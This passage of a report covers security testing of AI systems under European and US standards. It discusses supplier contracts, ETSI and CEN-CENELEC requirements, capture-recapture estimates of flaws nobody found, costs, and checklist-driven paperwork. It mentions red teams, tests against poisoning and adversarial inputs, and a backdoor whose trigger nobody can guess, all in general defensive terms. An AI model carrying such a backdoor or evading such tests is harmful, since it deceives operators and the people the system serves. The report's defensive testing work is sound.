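If a freelancer writes the upload service or another firm trains the model, the company needs the right to see how they tested it. AESIA suggests contract clauses that require:

- periodic security audits, with the results open to the customer;
- certification to standards such as ISO 27001, or ISO 27017 for cloud services;
- regular SAST and DAST, with deadlines for fixing critical vulnerabilities;
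- protection of confidential data and intellectual property;
- a plan for responding to incidents.

These clauses suit a supplier of ordinary software better than a supplier of models. An ISO 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages information security, so it is weak evidence about any one product. SAST and DAST reveal almost nothing about learned behaviour. A contract for a trained model should also require evasion and extraction tests against a stated attacker, a description of the training data, signed files and advance notice of each new version. The company should reserve the right to repeat the tests itself.

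ETSI's standard requires a due diligence assessment of external providers and cryptographic hashes for model components that developers share. It also requires new evaluations of any released model that a developer or operator intends to use, so a supplier's own test report would not be enough.

The company has no contract with the maintainers of most open-source libraries, so they have no obligations to it. Help Net Security's summary of the CIS and SAFECode guide recommends filling such gaps with scans, tests and feedback. If a supplier builds the entire system, the company is still the provider under the AI Act, and AESIA expects all the measures in its guide to apply to the supplier's work.

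### Estimating what everyone missed

Suppose two outside teams test the same release for two weeks, with the same access and without sharing their findings. Team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, with 6 in common. Together, they find 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws.

Biologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for flaws. Team B found 6 of team A's 12 flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. If its 10 flaws are half of the total, the total is:

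12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

About four flaws would then remain unknown, but this estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 19.4 flaws, with a 95% range from the 16 known flaws to about 25.

The result also depends on how the teams match their findings. If they decide that one of the six shared flaws is two different ones, the overlap falls to five and the number of known flaws rises to 17. The estimated total becomes 24, which raises the estimated number of unknown flaws from four to seven. The teams should therefore match findings by cause and location, because a CWE label alone is too broad.

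The calculation assumes that team B is as likely to find a flaw that team A found as one that team A missed. SAST and a red team violate this assumption badly. Imagine a system with 20 flaws in its code and another 20 in its learned behaviour and local settings. SAST finds 12 of the code flaws and none of the others. The red team finds eight of the others and two code flaws, one of which SAST also found. The formula gives:

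12 × 10 ÷ 1 = 120

The true number is 40. The overlap is small because the two searches covered different places, but the formula converts a small overlap into a high estimate of the flaws that remain. If the red team's two code flaws had both been new, the overlap would have been zero and the formula would have given no estimate.

The estimate can also be too low, which is more dangerous because the result looks reasonable. Suppose the system has 20 easy flaws and 20 that neither team has the skill or time to find. One team could find 12 of the easy flaws and the other 10, with 6 in common, and the estimate would be 20 instead of 40. The estimate would also leave out a backdoor with a trigger that nobody can guess.

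The company should therefore make a separate estimate for each class of flaw, use two searches that can both find flaws of that class, and treat the result as a minimum. A cheaper alternative is to plant flaws in a test copy. If testers find seven of ten planted permission errors, their recall is about 70%. If they also find 14 real permission errors, that would suggest a total of 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 real ones. Planted flaws are often easier to find than real ones, so this estimate is probably too low as well.

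### What the standards require

ETSI EN 304 223 is the only current European document discussed here that is already a full standard. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. It requires developers to security-test every model and system before release, and operators to test before deployment with the developers' support. It recommends that both use independent testers with relevant skills, and that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

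A small town would struggle to design its own tests of the benefits system, so the company could supply a ready-made set with each installation. The ETSI standard doesn't prescribe SAST, DAST or a testing frequency. Estonia's listing of the standard doesn't link it to any EU directive or regulation, so following it probably doesn't create a legal presumption that a system complies with the AI Act.

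The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (May 2026), relates more directly to the Act than ETSI's text does, because it supports Article 15(5). It went to the European standards bodies' members for comment and may still change. Its clause on testing is more specific than ETSI's text and covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality tests, red teams, acceptance criteria, and the events in a system's life that trigger tests. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

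The draft covers only threats specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. A provider that relied on the draft alone could test thoroughly for adversarial examples and still ship a system with an outdated PDF reader.

Another draft, prEN 18286, concerns the quality management system under Article 17, so it should deal more with the procedures, owners and records around the tests than with the attacks themselves. It was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, so providers should check its current status. They should search for it as prEN 18286, the number in the guide's reference list, because the guide's introduction calls it prEN 18228.

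In the United States, NIST's SP 800-218A, published in final form on 26 July 2024, adds practices for AI model development to NIST's general framework for secure software. It covers generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could also be used for dangerous purposes, so it is more relevant to a language model that summarises reports than to the benefits classifier.

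The parent framework, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, applies to both. It groups its practices into preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST published the final version 1.1 in February 2022. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) released a public draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025. According to NIST, the draft adds practices for continuous process improvement and reliable updates. NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by 31 March 2026, but its project page still listed version 1.1 as final in mid-April.

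None of these documents replaces the others. For the benefits company, the NIST framework is a sensible basis for ordinary software security, and the draft prEN 18282 is the best guide to testing the model. ETSI's standard is the most useful for dividing the work between the company and the towns.

### What it costs a small provider

An invented budget gives an idea of the scale. Suppose the company spends three hours a week on component matches and code alerts, one day on each of four new models a year, and three days on each of four releases. Over 48 weeks, that comes to:

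18 + 4 + 12 = 34 working days

This is about 15% of one person's year. Ten days of outside testing at €1,000 a day would add €10,000. The tools, many of them free, cost little by comparison. These figures exclude set-up time and repairs, and repairing a badly built system could easily take longer than all the tests.

Reading alerts takes more than half of those 34 days, so better filtering would save more than cheaper scanners. The company should hesitate to cut the outside test, because its own staff share assumptions about how the system works.

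AESIA quotes a recital of the AI Act that allows microenterprises to meet the quality management system requirement in a simplified way, provided that the level of protection stays the same. The recital describes this requirement as "one of the most costly obligations".

### Paperwork instead of security

A sceptic could object, with some reason, that these records mainly protect the company from inspectors. An inspector can check in an hour whether every test has a record, but may need weeks to find out whether the tests were any good, so a company under pressure has reason to work on the records rather than the tests. Gates can make this worse, because if only critical findings block a release, developers have an incentive to rate a critical finding as high.

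The guidance doesn't entirely avoid the problem. AESIA suggests evidence of monitoring the security indicators as one way to demonstrate quality, but a company can faithfully monitor an indicator that measures nothing useful. NIST states that its framework is not meant as a checklist. CIS and SAFECode link each practice to roles and to documents that can serve as evidence. They say this moves companies beyond checklists, but a list of documents could just as easily become another checklist.

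Some records do improve security. Without the record of run 118, a developer who turned attachment saving back on two years later might never learn why it was off. With the component inventory, the company can identify within minutes which towns run a vulnerable version. A practical rule is to drop documents that nobody uses to make a decision and that no law requires.

The company can also track results that are harder to fake, such as the number of flaws outsiders report after release, the days until every town has the fix, and the number of old flaws that return. It should also look at how often each gate has stopped a version. If a gate has blocked nothing for a year, the developers may be very careful, or the test behind it may have stopped working. The tester can find out by planting a known flaw in a test build and checking whether the gate stops the build.
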